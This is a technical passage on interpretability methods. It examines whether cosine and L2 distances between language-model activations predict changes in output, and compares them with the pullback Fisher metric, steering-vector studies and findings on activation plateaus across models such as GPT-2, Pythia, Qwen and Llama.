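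With the numbers from the example, let $h = (10, 1, 0)$ and $u = (0, -1.5, 0)$. The unmodified model ends at (10, −0.5, 0) and answers B. The modified model, in which $h$ is doubled, ends at (20, 0.5, 0) and answers A, even though the cosine distance at the intervention site is 0. The L2 distance is nonzero, but it is almost the same as for adding 10 to the third entry.

### A few very large dimensions

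Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each dimension, that is, each position in the activation:

$$\cos(a,b) = \sum_i \frac{a_i b_i}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

In the example, the first entry contributes 100/101 of the similarity between $h$ and itself, and the entry that decides the answer contributes 1/101. Reversing that entry lowers the similarity by only 2/101, or about 0.02.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found the same imbalance in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They split the average cosine similarity between random pairs of Wikipedia tokens into the contribution from each dimension. In two late layers of XLNet, one dimension out of 768 accounted for about 99% of the total. In the final layer, the leading dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

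A large entry that never varied would push all similarities towards 1 but leave their order mostly intact. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the leading dimensions and compared the similarities of the same pairs before and after. In XLNet's last layer, the similarities computed without one dimension explained only 3% of the variance in the original ones. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% when one dimension was removed and 23% when three were removed. The results for Euclidean distance were similar.

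They then set each dimension to zero in turn and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without it. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT. They proposed standardisation, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation before computing the cosine. This brought the similarities closer to human ratings of word similarity in almost every layer, but they did not check whether the standardised similarities tracked changes in the model's output.

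Newer models still have such dimensions, but their size varies widely. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7B OLMo model. Later work has also qualified the idea that these dimensions do little. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that large last-layer dimensions in many models favour frequent words, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that removing a model's largest activations can degrade its quality. A dimension that dominates cosine similarity may therefore affect behaviour, but its share of the cosine doesn't indicate how much.

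In a recent example, Nguyen and colleagues built a separate negation vector for each of four languages. In Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, one dimension accounted for 84% to 93% of each vector's squared length, and the average cosine similarity between languages was 0.96. When they set that dimension to zero, the similarity fell to 0.64 in the 4B model and 0.67 in the 12B model, but the share of translations that the vectors reversed changed by half a percentage point or less on average, and by 4 points at most.

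This comparison does not isolate the effect of the largest dimension, because after zeroing it, Nguyen and colleagues rescaled the vectors to their original length, which enlarged the remaining entries by a factor of about 2.5 to 4. The effect on cosine similarity is still clear, though it does not always go in the same direction. Zeroing the largest dimension raised the similarity from 0.54 to 0.64 in Gemma-3-1B but made almost no difference in the Qwen and Llama models.

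### The coordinate argument

Standardisation changes the cosines between activations without changing the model, and so do many other transformations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study this in a network with two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, and no non-linear functions. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,x$$

The right-hand side describes a network whose hidden activation is $Qh$ instead of $h$. The second layer undoes the transformation, so the two networks give the same output for every possible input. The cosine between two activations, however, becomes

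$$\cos(Qa, Qb) = \frac{a^\top Q^\top Q\, b}{\|Qa\|\,\|Qb\|}$$

This equals the original cosine for every pair only if $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, with or without a uniform change of scale.

In the three-number example without normalisation, let $Q$ divide the first entry by 10. The unembedding rows need no adjustment, because their first entries are 0. The original activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and the one that reverses the answer becomes (1, −1, 0). Their cosine distance rises from 0.02 to 1, although the model's behaviour does not change. If $Q$ multiplies the first entry by 10 instead, the distance falls to 0.0002.

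A researcher can insert any invertible matrix $Q$ after one layer of a transformer and $Q^{-1}$ before the next. The extra step is needed because the transformer's normalisation depends on the coordinates, so its existing weights cannot absorb every $Q$. Inserting the pair can change the cosines and L2 distances measured between the two layers without changing the model's behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot determine which cosine or L2 distance is right.

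Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested how much this freedom matters across ten models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Each model processed the same 200 passages from Wikipedia. For every pair of passages $i$ and $j$, Picozzi computed the cosine distance between the model's activations and also a distance between its next-token distributions,

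$$d_{ij} = 2\arccos\sum_u \sqrt{p_i(u)\,p_j(u)}$$

which depends only on the probabilities. Picozzi then checked whether different models ranked the pairs in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.88 for the output distances, 0.62 for activations from the middle of the network and 0.61 for those from the last layer. Random invertible transformations of the activations lowered the agreement between activation distances further, while the agreement between output distances stayed the same. (The pullback Fisher metric extends this output-based approach to distances between activations.)

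The figure of 0.62 also counts against a strong version of the coordinate argument. If training set coordinates arbitrarily, we would expect little agreement between the activation distances of separate models. Picozzi calls this agreement "an empirical property of training", meaning that it occurs but does not follow from the models behaving alike. The experiment compares different passages in unmodified models, so it does not measure how well distance tracks the effect of an intervention.

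Researchers who use embedding distance can reasonably reply to the coordinate argument that they normally compare interventions within one trained model, whose coordinates are fixed. The argument proves that distance need not track behaviour in every equivalent version of a model, but distance might still track it in the version that training produced. In the example, if every intervention lowers the second entry by some amount, a larger distance always means a larger effect. Yoo's high rank correlations for the Pythia models are evidence of such a regularity.

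Braun and colleagues give one reason to expect such regularities. They prove that, in their linear networks, the solutions least sensitive to random noise in the weights are those with the smallest combined size of hidden activations and output weights. For these solutions, the training data determine the hidden activations up to rotation and reflection, which do not change cosines. Such a solution would not have a 10 in an entry that has no effect on the output. Neither robustness to input noise nor good performance on new data constrains the hidden activations in this way.

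It is unclear how closely language models approach this ideal. Some of their dimensions have very large values, which suggests that training does not always give them well-behaved coordinates. These outliers depend partly on the training method. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that lacks the usual outliers because its developers used a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Non-linear networks can also produce the same outputs from very different hidden activations. Braun and colleagues changed the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits until its hidden activations for 1,024 images, laid out as a grid, formed a picture of two elephants. The network's answers on the whole training set stayed the same.

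### Do similar outputs imply similar activations?

Theorems on this question usually compare two whole models rather than one model before and after an intervention. One such theorem is the converse of the coordinate argument at the last layer. If two language models give the same next-token probabilities on every input, their final activations must be related by an invertible linear transformation, provided that the activations and unembedding rows of one model each span the activation space.

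Almost equal output probabilities do not guarantee similar activations. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation brings their final activations close together. In the first model they construct, each activation is closest in direction to the unembedding row of the token it predicts. They build the second by shuffling the rows among the tokens and moving the activations with them, so each activation still predicts the same token but has different neighbours. As the rows grow longer, both models give their top token a probability close to 1. The KL divergence therefore approaches zero, but the two arrangements of activations remain just as different. They also found dissimilar activations in image classifiers with similarly good performance.

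The result depends on the output metric. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that closeness in logits does force the final activations to be close to a linear transformation of each other. KL divergence gives a guarantee only through the smallest probability $\tau$ that either model assigns to any token:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

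where $d_{\text{logit}}^2$ is the average squared L2 distance between the two models' logits after centring. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 would permit a squared logit distance of 23,000.

Nielsen and colleagues confirmed the difference by training small student models to imitate a teacher on artificial data with seven classes. They measured similarity by mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when one set of activations is a linear transformation of the other. All the students classified 99.9% of the test inputs correctly, but those trained to match the teacher's logits scored 0.999 for similarity, while those trained to minimise KL divergence scored 0.58. A small KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that two models represent inputs similarly.

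### Do similar activations imply similar outputs?

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. They do not define similarity by distance, so their result is compatible with the three-number example, in which two activations at a cosine distance of 0.02 give opposite answers.

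Here, a representation is the whole collection of activations that a model produces across its inputs. Two representations are similar if they contain the same information about the input, so that someone who knows one would learn nothing more about the input from the other. They are functionally similar if they contain the same information about the correct answer. If the input determines the answer, similarity implies functional similarity, because two representations with the same information about the input also have the same information about the answer. The reverse fails because two representations can both contain the answer but differ in what else they retain, such as the language of the prompt.

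The definition also assumes an ideal read-out that can extract whatever information is present, whereas an intervention experiment keeps the model's existing read-out. Suppose someone reverses the sign of the second entry for every input in the example. The new activations contain the same information as the old ones, so the two representations are similar in Almudévar and Ortega's sense. But the existing read-out now gives A where the answer is B and B where it is A, although a new read-out with those two rows exchanged would recover every answer.

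Two representations can be a tiny cosine distance apart without being similar in this sense. Setting the second entry to zero for every input turns both (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0) into (10, 0, 0). Each moves by a cosine distance of only 0.005, but no read-out can then recover the answer. The theorem therefore does not justify treating a small cosine distance as a sign that behaviour has stayed the same. It also does not cover removing a whole layer, for which Hinostroza and colleagues prove a separate result.

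## Is there an internal distance that does match output change?

For small changes in an activation, two standard approximations estimate the resulting change in the output. One applies to task metrics such as the logit difference, and the other to KL divergence. Unlike L2 and cosine distance, both account for how later layers transform the activation change.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of an activation patch without running the patched model. If $m$ is the output metric, $h$ the current activation and $\delta$ the change that the patch would make, then

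$$m(h+\delta) - m(h) \approx \nabla m(h)\cdot\delta$$

The gradient $\nabla m(h)$ lists how fast $m$ rises as each entry of $h$ increases. At the final activation of a model without normalisation, the gradient of the logit difference is $w_A - w_B$, and the formula is exact. At earlier layers, the gradient also includes the effect of every layer between $h$ and the final activation.

The main advantage is speed. To estimate the effect of patching clean activations into a corrupted run, a researcher saves the activations from both runs and computes all the gradients in one backward pass through the corrupted run. These two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every head, neuron and token position, whereas activation patching needs a separate run for each.

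The estimate is accurate only if the metric changes almost linearly with the activation. In the earlier model with final activation (10, 1, 0), the sign of the second entry decides between A and B, and the probability of A initially rises by 0.21 per unit of that entry. Attribution patching therefore predicts that lowering the entry by 2, which reverses the answer, will reduce the probability by 0.42, but it actually falls by 0.76. Normalisation causes a different error. Adding 10 to the third entry lowers the normalised logit difference from 2 to 1.42, but the predicted change is 0 because the slope with respect to that entry is zero at the original activation.

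Attribution patching works best when the change is small compared with the residual stream. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, it closely matches activation patching for individual attention heads and most layer outputs, but not for the whole residual stream at a token or for the first MLP.

More recently, Picozzi removed single features from the activations of Pythia-410M. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to break activations into a small number of interpretable parts. Over 303 removals, the attribution estimate had a rank correlation of 0.987 with the size of the actual effect on a chosen set of tokens.

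### From an activation change to KL divergence

KL divergence from the unmodified model is at its minimum when $\delta = 0$, so its gradient there is zero and can't be used to estimate the divergence. The first informative term in the Taylor expansion is quadratic in $\delta$.

Suppose an intervention changes the logit of each token $u$ by $s_u$, and the unmodified model gives that token the probability $p_u$. Putting the new logits into the softmax gives

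$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log \sum_u p_u e^{s_u} - \sum_u p_u s_u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_p(s)$$

The first expression is exact. The second is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its current probability. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero, which is correct because such a shift doesn't change the softmax output.

Two matrices connect this variance to $\delta$. The Jacobian $J$ describes the later layers, including the final normalisation. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which entry $i$ of the rescaled final activation changes when entry $j$ of $h$ changes, so a small change $\delta$ arrives at the end of the network as approximately $J\delta$. The logit of token $u$ then changes by about $w_u \cdot J\delta$, where $w_u$ is its unembedding row. The matrix $H$ is the covariance of these rows under the current prediction:

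$$H = \sum_u p_u (w_u - \bar{w})(w_u - \bar{w})^\top, \qquad \bar{w} = \sum_u p_u w_u$$

It records which directions at the end of the network separate the tokens that the model currently considers likely. The variance of the logit changes is $(J\delta)^\top H (J\delta)$, which gives

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top H J$$

$G$ is the pullback Fisher metric. $H$ is the Fisher information of the next-token distribution, which measures how sensitive the distribution is to its parameters, and $J$ pulls $H$ back to the layer of the intervention.

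In the example without normalisation there are no later layers, so $J$ is the identity and $G$ equals $H$. Only the second entry of the activation affects the output, so $G$ has a single non-zero entry, $4p_A(1-p_A) = 0.42$. For an increase of 0.1 in the second entry, the formula predicts a KL divergence of $\frac{1}{2}(0.42)(0.1)^2 = 0.0021$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the true value is 0.0020.

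For the reversal from 1 to −1, the formula predicts 0.84, but the true value is 1.52. The formula also predicts 0.84 for raising the entry from 1 to 3, because a quadratic formula gives the same result for equal changes in opposite directions. The true value for that change is only 0.35, because the model already gave A a fairly high probability.

The pullback Fisher metric also avoids the coordinate problem. When an invertible matrix $Q$ transforms the activations, $\delta$ becomes $Q\delta$ and $G$ becomes $Q^{-\top} G Q^{-1}$, so $\delta^\top G \delta$ does not change. In the example, the predicted KL divergence for the reversal is therefore 0.84 whatever $Q$ is.

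### When would L2 or cosine distance rank changes correctly?

L2 distance ranks all small changes at an activation correctly only if $G = cI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $c$ a positive constant. The output must be equally sensitive to every direction. Cosine distance has a different requirement. For a small change, it is about half the squared length of the part of $\delta$ at right angles to $h$, divided by $\|h\|^2$. It therefore needs

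$$G = \frac{c}{\|h\|^2}\left(I - \frac{h h^\top}{\|h\|^2}\right)$$

which means no sensitivity along $h$ itself and equal sensitivity in every direction at right angles to it.

The condition on $G$ can be weaker for a particular set of interventions. If they are all multiples of one vector, L2 distance orders their predicted KL divergences correctly for any $G$, unless those divergences are all zero. Comparing interventions on different prompts also requires $c$ to be the same for every prompt.

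Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, computed $G$ exactly for GPT-2 small and measured how far it is from the closest multiple of the identity. Their measure is the size of the difference relative to the size of $G$, where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They show that

$$\min_c \frac{\|G - cI\|}{\|G\|} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{r}{d}}, \qquad r = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

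Here $d$ is the number of entries in an activation, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are the output's sensitivities along $d$ perpendicular directions. If the output is equally sensitive to $k$ of these directions and unaffected by the rest, $r$ equals $k$. In the three-number example, $r$ is 1, so the deviation is $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82.

In GPT-2 small, the median deviation was 0.996 at layer 3, 0.994 at layer 6, 0.978 at layer 9 and 0.980 at layer 11. These correspond to $r$ between about 6 and 34, out of 768. At every layer, the most sensitive direction was at least 49 million times as sensitive as the least sensitive one, so two changes of the same length can have very different effects.

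Most pairs of changes differ much less. A random vector mixes sensitive and insensitive directions, and for random changes of equal length the predicted KL divergence has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/r}$ times its mean. That is 58% of the mean when $r$ is 6 and 24% when $r$ is 34. If a study's interventions resemble random vectors and vary widely in length, L2 distance can therefore rank them fairly well even though $G$ is far from a multiple of the identity. This may partly explain Yoo's high correlations in the Pythia models. The same reasoning doesn't apply to changes that a researcher or an algorithm has chosen for their direction.

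For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues estimated only the 50 most sensitive directions. Within those 50, sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of three to six directions, by a related entropy-based measure. This is consistent with the GPT-2 results, but it does not give the deviation for the full matrix.

### How accurate is the formula?

Picozzi compared predicted and measured KL divergence for small changes in 11 models from six families, with between 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Picozzi made the changes a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each network, which gave 99 measurements. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The prediction had no fitted constants, so these results strongly support the formula for small changes.

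The feature removals in Pythia-410M are closer to ordinary interpretability experiments, because each one sets an active feature to zero instead of making an arbitrarily small change. The predicted KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured one, compared with 0.896 for a simpler predictor, the feature's activation strength. If the feature directions all have length one, as is common in sparse autoencoders, activation strength equals the L2 distance between the activations with and without the feature. The result would then favour $G$ over L2 distance, but also show that L2 distance can rank removals of this kind reasonably well.

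Predictions made with $G$ become less accurate as interventions grow. Picozzi also used $G$ to predict how much more KL divergence one steering direction would cause than another for the same effect on the target. At three increasing intervention sizes, the largest ten times the smallest, the measured value averaged 0.918, 0.860 and 0.755 times the predicted one. Part of the error comes from the softmax, as in the reversal from 1 to −1, and part comes from the later layers, which respond nonlinearly to a change.

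### Does the metric produce better steering vectors?

Steering reverses the problem, because the researcher starts from a desired effect and looks for an activation change that disturbs the output as little as possible. Let $q$ be the gradient of the target score and $\rho$ the desired increase. Minimising $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top G \delta$ subject to $q \cdot \delta = \rho$ gives

$$\delta^* = \frac{\rho\, G^{-1} q}{q^\top G^{-1} q}$$

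If $G$ were a multiple of the identity, the best direction would be $q$ itself. Otherwise, how much worse $q$ is depends on how it relates to the sensitive directions. Suppose an activation has two entries, with sensitivities of 1 and 100. For $q = (1, 1)$, steering along $q$ causes 25.5 times as much predicted KL divergence as steering along $\delta^*$. For $q = (1, 0)$, the two directions are the same. So when $G$ is far from a multiple of the identity, $\delta^*$ can be much better than $q$, but it isn't always.

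Wang and colleagues tested this on verb endings by steering models from "run" towards "runs", "running" or "ran" until the new form reached a set share of the probability. They then measured off-target KL divergence, the change in the relative probabilities of all tokens outside the verb pairs. They compared their method with five existing steering methods and with a Euclidean version of it that steers along $q$. The table gives each alternative's median off-target KL divergence divided by that of their method, so values above 1 favour $G$.

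| Model | Layers | Five existing methods | Euclidean version | Cases in which $G$ beat the Euclidean version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3, 6, 9, 11 | 1.42 to 6.52 | 1.30 | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8, 16 | 2.20 to 3.50 | 1.79 | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6, 18 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 2.45 | 87% |

The Euclidean version is the fairest comparison because the existing methods also choose their target direction differently. The advantage over it is moderate and varies a lot between cases. In Llama-3-8B, the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.90 to 5.13. The Qwen figure covers only the 165 cases in which both versions reached all four target levels, and the Euclidean version reached 23% to 36% of individual targets at those layers. About three quarters of the way through the two larger models, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

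Wang and colleagues also modified $\delta^*$ before applying it. Its component along $q$ was often so small that reaching the target would have taken impractically large steps, so they fixed that component and used $G$ only to choose the rest of the direction. The ratios therefore measure the benefit of this modified direction.

Off-target KL divergence rose when Wang and colleagues left out the Jacobian by replacing $G$ with $H$, which describes sensitivity at the final activation. It was higher at every layer they tested in GPT-2 small and Qwen3-8B, with median ratios from 1.35 to 3.56. In the early and middle layers of the two larger models, $H$ barely changed the direction, and the result had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with $q$.

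They also derive a reason not to judge a steering vector by its cosine similarity to the best one. If $\delta$ achieves the same increase in the target score as $\delta^*$, its extra KL divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta - \delta^*)^\top G\,(\delta - \delta^*)$$

A small error in a sensitive direction can add far more than a large error in a direction with almost no sensitivity.

Picozzi's steering tests show larger gains. Across 3,515 measurements, Euclidean steering caused on average about 12 times as much off-target KL divergence a quarter of the way through the network, and 6.6 times as much at three quarters. The models, targets and step sizes differ from those of Wang and colleagues, so the ratios are not directly comparable. In both studies, the benefit was smallest late in the larger networks, but in GPT-2 small it persisted even at layer 11.

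### Distances between prompts

The same metric can be applied to the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, asked whether it could rank rewordings of a prompt by how much they change the reply. They wrote 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each by replacing one token. Among the versions of each message, they compared several distances with a symmetric form of the KL divergence between the model's predictions. The table gives the average rank correlation.

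| Distance between two prompts | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Cosine | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher, computed at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fisher, averaged over both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher, added up along the line between them | 0.84 | 0.91 |

In the message "someone stole my card can you shut it down", replacing "you" with "Vous", which is close to it in Qwen's multilingual vocabulary, made the model reply in French. This was the most disruptive of the 50 edits. It ranked 32nd by L2 distance and second by Fisher distance along the line.

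Cavanagh and colleagues chose replacements from each token's nearest neighbours, so the L2 distances within a family varied by only 15% to 19% around their mean. This narrow range made it hard to rank the replacements' effects by L2 distance, and the low correlations might not hold for edits of more varied sizes.

The gap between the Fisher rows shows how quickly the local approximation becomes inaccurate. Replacing a whole token is a large step, and the metric changes along the way. Halfway between two prompts, where the vectors do not correspond to any real token, Qwen was about 1.6 times as sensitive as at either end, and GPT-2 was about 4 times as sensitive.

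Adding up the distance along the line requires running the model on the edited prompt, which already gives the exact KL divergence. A useful predictor would have to work from the original prompt alone. For pairs of an original message and one of its edits, the Fisher distance computed at the original had a correlation of 0.35 with output change in GPT-2, compared with 0.06 for L2 distance. In Qwen the correlations were 0.22 and 0.21, so the Fisher metric gave almost no improvement over L2.

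### Computing the distance without the full matrix

A researcher can predict the effect of one known change $\delta$ without constructing $G$. They run the later layers twice, once with a tiny multiple of $\delta$ added and once with it subtracted, and estimate $J\delta$ from the difference. Multiplying $J\delta$ by the unembedding gives the logit changes, and half their variance is the predicted KL divergence. But applying the intervention takes only one run and gives the exact KL divergence. The metric saves computation only when a researcher has many candidate changes to score at the same activation or is searching for a good direction.

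Finding $\delta^*$ requires solving a system of equations that involves $G$. In a model with 4,096 entries per activation, building $J$ would take thousands of passes for every prompt. Wang and colleagues avoid this by computing only products of the form

$$Gv = J^\top\big(H(Jv)\big)$$

from right to left. Each product takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the later layers. They use 140 products to find the most sensitive directions and solve the equations within those, keeping only the 1,000 most likely tokens when computing $H$. For each prompt, they put the cost of this step at about 280 partial forward passes. Picozzi uses conjugate gradients, an iterative method that also needs only such products. With the settings in that study, it takes at most 85 iterations in exact arithmetic, however wide the model is.

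Both methods add a small multiple of the identity to $G$ before solving, because many of its sensitivities are close to zero. This brings back some dependence on coordinates, since adding the identity before transforming the activations is generally not equivalent to adding it afterward. The computed directions also depend on numerical precision. In Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, the directions Picozzi computed in 16-bit arithmetic had absolute cosine similarities of only 0.06 to 0.54 with those computed in 32-bit arithmetic.

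### What the metric leaves out

$G$ depends on the input. At (10, 1, 0) the non-zero entry in the example is 0.42, but at (10, 3, 0), where the model is almost certain of A, it is 0.0099, so the same small change has about forty times less effect on the output. Averaging $G$ over several prompts is one way to obtain a steering vector that works for many. Picozzi averaged it over four reference prompts and compared the resulting vectors with Euclidean ones that had the same effect on the prompts used to build them. On continuations of the reference prompts, the KL divergence was about three to six times lower for the vectors built with the averaged $G$.

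The metric normally covers only the next token. Cavanagh and colleagues measured the first token of the chatbot's reply, so they would have counted an edit as harmless if it left the opening word alone but changed the advice that followed. Picozzi partly checks for this by summing the KL divergence over every position in a fixed reference continuation. This is teacher forcing, however, so the test excludes cases in which one altered word leads to a different reply.

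Like KL divergence, the metric doesn't distinguish output changes that matter to a researcher from those that don't, so a researcher who cares about a particular answer also needs the gradient of a task metric. Picozzi combined the two by dividing the squared predicted effect on a chosen set of tokens by $\delta^\top G \delta$. In the feature removals, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.935 with the share of the total probability change that fell on those tokens, compared with 0.506 for attribution patching. The ratio's correlation with the size of the effect on those tokens was only 0.525, far below that of attribution patching.

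## What happens to a change as it passes through later layers?

The pullback Fisher metric is accurate for small changes, but many interpretability experiments make large ones. To see how a model responds to these, researchers take an activation $a$, choose a direction $d$, run the remaining layers on $a + \alpha d$ for gradually increasing values of $\alpha$, and plot the change in output against the distance moved. If embedding distance were proportional to behavioural effect, the plot would be a straight line.

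### A flat start and a sudden rise

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus and Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, ran GPT-2 small on ten-token pieces of web text, changed the last token's activation after the first layer, and measured the KL divergence at the output. In one version, they rotated the activation in a random direction and kept its length fixed. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, where the cosine distance from the original activation was 0.23 and the L2 distance was 68% of the activation's length.

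Researchers call the flat stretch an activation plateau. It appeared around activations that GPT-2 had computed from real text, but not around artificial ones drawn from a normal distribution. Heimersheim and Mendel suspected that a form of error correction produces the plateau. If a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions, the features interfere slightly with each other, and later layers have to suppress this noise. They also warned that the explanation might be more trivial, and that GPT-2 might simply behave oddly on unusual activations.

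Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found a similar pattern in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They again changed the activation after the first layer, but moved it from one prompt's activation to another's in 50 equal steps rather than in a random direction. They measured the L2 distance between the changed and unchanged activations after the last layer.

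For example, "The house at the end of the street was very" leads Qwen2-0.5B to predict "quiet", while "The house at the end of the street was in" leads it to predict "a". As the activation moved from the first prompt's to the second's, the output distance was flat at first, jumped near the middle and was then flat again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it rose almost in a straight line. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the activation space contains stable regions, within which the output changes little, separated by narrow boundaries. The first two prompts lie in different regions, and the last two probably share one.

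They then repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

Stable regions make it hard to infer a change's effect from the distance moved at the intervention site. A long move within a region may have almost no effect on the prediction, even when a much shorter move across a boundary would change it.

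Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, confirmed that such boundaries exist in newer Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They rotated one natural activation into another and measured how much the activation a few layers later changed per degree. It changed fastest partway through the rotation, which indicates a boundary between the two activations. They usually found no such peak between two artificial activations with realistic statistics.

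Finlayson and colleagues also used the boundaries to improve steering. A steering vector of fixed strength moves every activation by the same L2 distance, which may be enough to cross a boundary for one activation but not for another. They instead chose a strength for each activation that moved it into the target language's region. When they steered from English to Chinese, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens than a fixed strength did.

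### The role of the MLPs

In 2025, researchers traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the MLPs. They moved between two prompts as before, but held the output of every attention block at its average over all the steps, and the plateaus remained. When they held the MLP outputs fixed instead, the plateaus disappeared. A version of the model without layer normalisation gave almost the same curves, so normalisation isn't necessary for the effect. Finlayson and colleagues also attribute the error correction in their models mainly to the MLPs.

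The MLPs are most sensitive to their input near a boundary, so activations on opposite sides of it move apart, while those on the same side end up relatively close together. Each later layer repeats this, making the plateaus flatter and the jump between them steeper.

### Equal distances with unequal effects

To decide whether a change has an unusually large effect, researchers often compare it with a random change of the same L2 length. In early 2024, this comparison gave a puzzling result for sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into features and then reconstruct it with slight errors. In GPT-2 small, replacing residual-stream activations with their reconstructions caused about 2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as moving them the same L2 distance in random directions, so the reconstruction errors seemed unusually harmful.

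Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that most of the anomaly came from the choice of random direction. The original baseline was isotropic, meaning every direction was equally likely, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If ten of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions accounted for half of the variation in its activations, an isotropic change would put only about 1.3% of its squared length into those ten, whereas the difference between two typical activations would put about half there. If later layers depended mainly on those dimensions, the isotropic change would have much less effect at the same L2 distance.

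Lee and Heimersheim drew two artificial activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference between them as a random direction. At layer 6, moving along this direction caused nearly as much KL divergence as the reconstruction error. The match was weaker at some other layers, and they did not explain why.

The direction also had to exclude the original activation. Heimersheim and Mendel had used $x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{base}}$, which points from the original activation to another. Moving along it adds part of the target but also removes part of the original, and the removal alone can have a large effect. With this direction, they had found that GPT-2's output changed sooner when they moved towards another real activation than towards an artificial one. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) reproduced this in *Evaluating Synthetic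 Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, using 1,000 moves of each kind. The change in output rose most steeply at an average L2 distance of about 21 for real targets and 26 for artificial ones. But when Lee and Heimersheim used differences between two other activations, leaving out the original, real and artificial directions had almost the same effect. Heimersheim and Mendel later added a note that they were less confident in their result.

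A random baseline is therefore informative only if its changes resemble the changes under study in more than length. But matching the covariance does not make L2 distance a reliable measure of effect. Lee and Heimersheim also tested autoencoders trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. These autoencoders typically have large L2 errors but small KL divergence. When they lengthened the autoencoders' error vectors, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply.

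More recent work supports the idea that models are especially sensitive to directions that represent features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, built directions from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In six models, they rotated early activations along two such directions or a mixture of them and recorded the angle at which the plateau ended. They fitted the response to a sum of the form

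$$w_1 |v_1|^p + w_2 |v_2|^p$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the change's components along the two directions and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the model's sensitivities to them. If $p = 2$ and the sensitivities are equal, a mixture has the same effect as either pure direction at the same length. If $p$ is greater than 2, the mixture has less effect.

The measured value of $p$ was about 2.3 for the concept directions and about 2 for random ones. The effect of the higher value is small. If two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture of them has to be only about 5% longer than a change along one direction to end the plateau. Single directions differed much more in sensitivity, and the most responsive was up to about 70 times as responsive as the least, measured by KL divergence. A $p$ above 2 also means that no fixed quadratic formula, such as the one based on the pullback Fisher metric, can fully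 describe changes of this size.

### Late-layer distance and KL divergence

Because later layers transform a change so much, researchers often measure L2 or cosine distance near the end of the network instead of at the intervention site. This distance includes the effects of most of the layers in between. Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus in late-layer L2 and cosine distance as well as in KL divergence, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that their conclusions hold for all three measures. In three pairs of prompts, Janiak and colleagues found that the logit difference between the two competing predictions followed much the same curve as the late-layer L2 distance.

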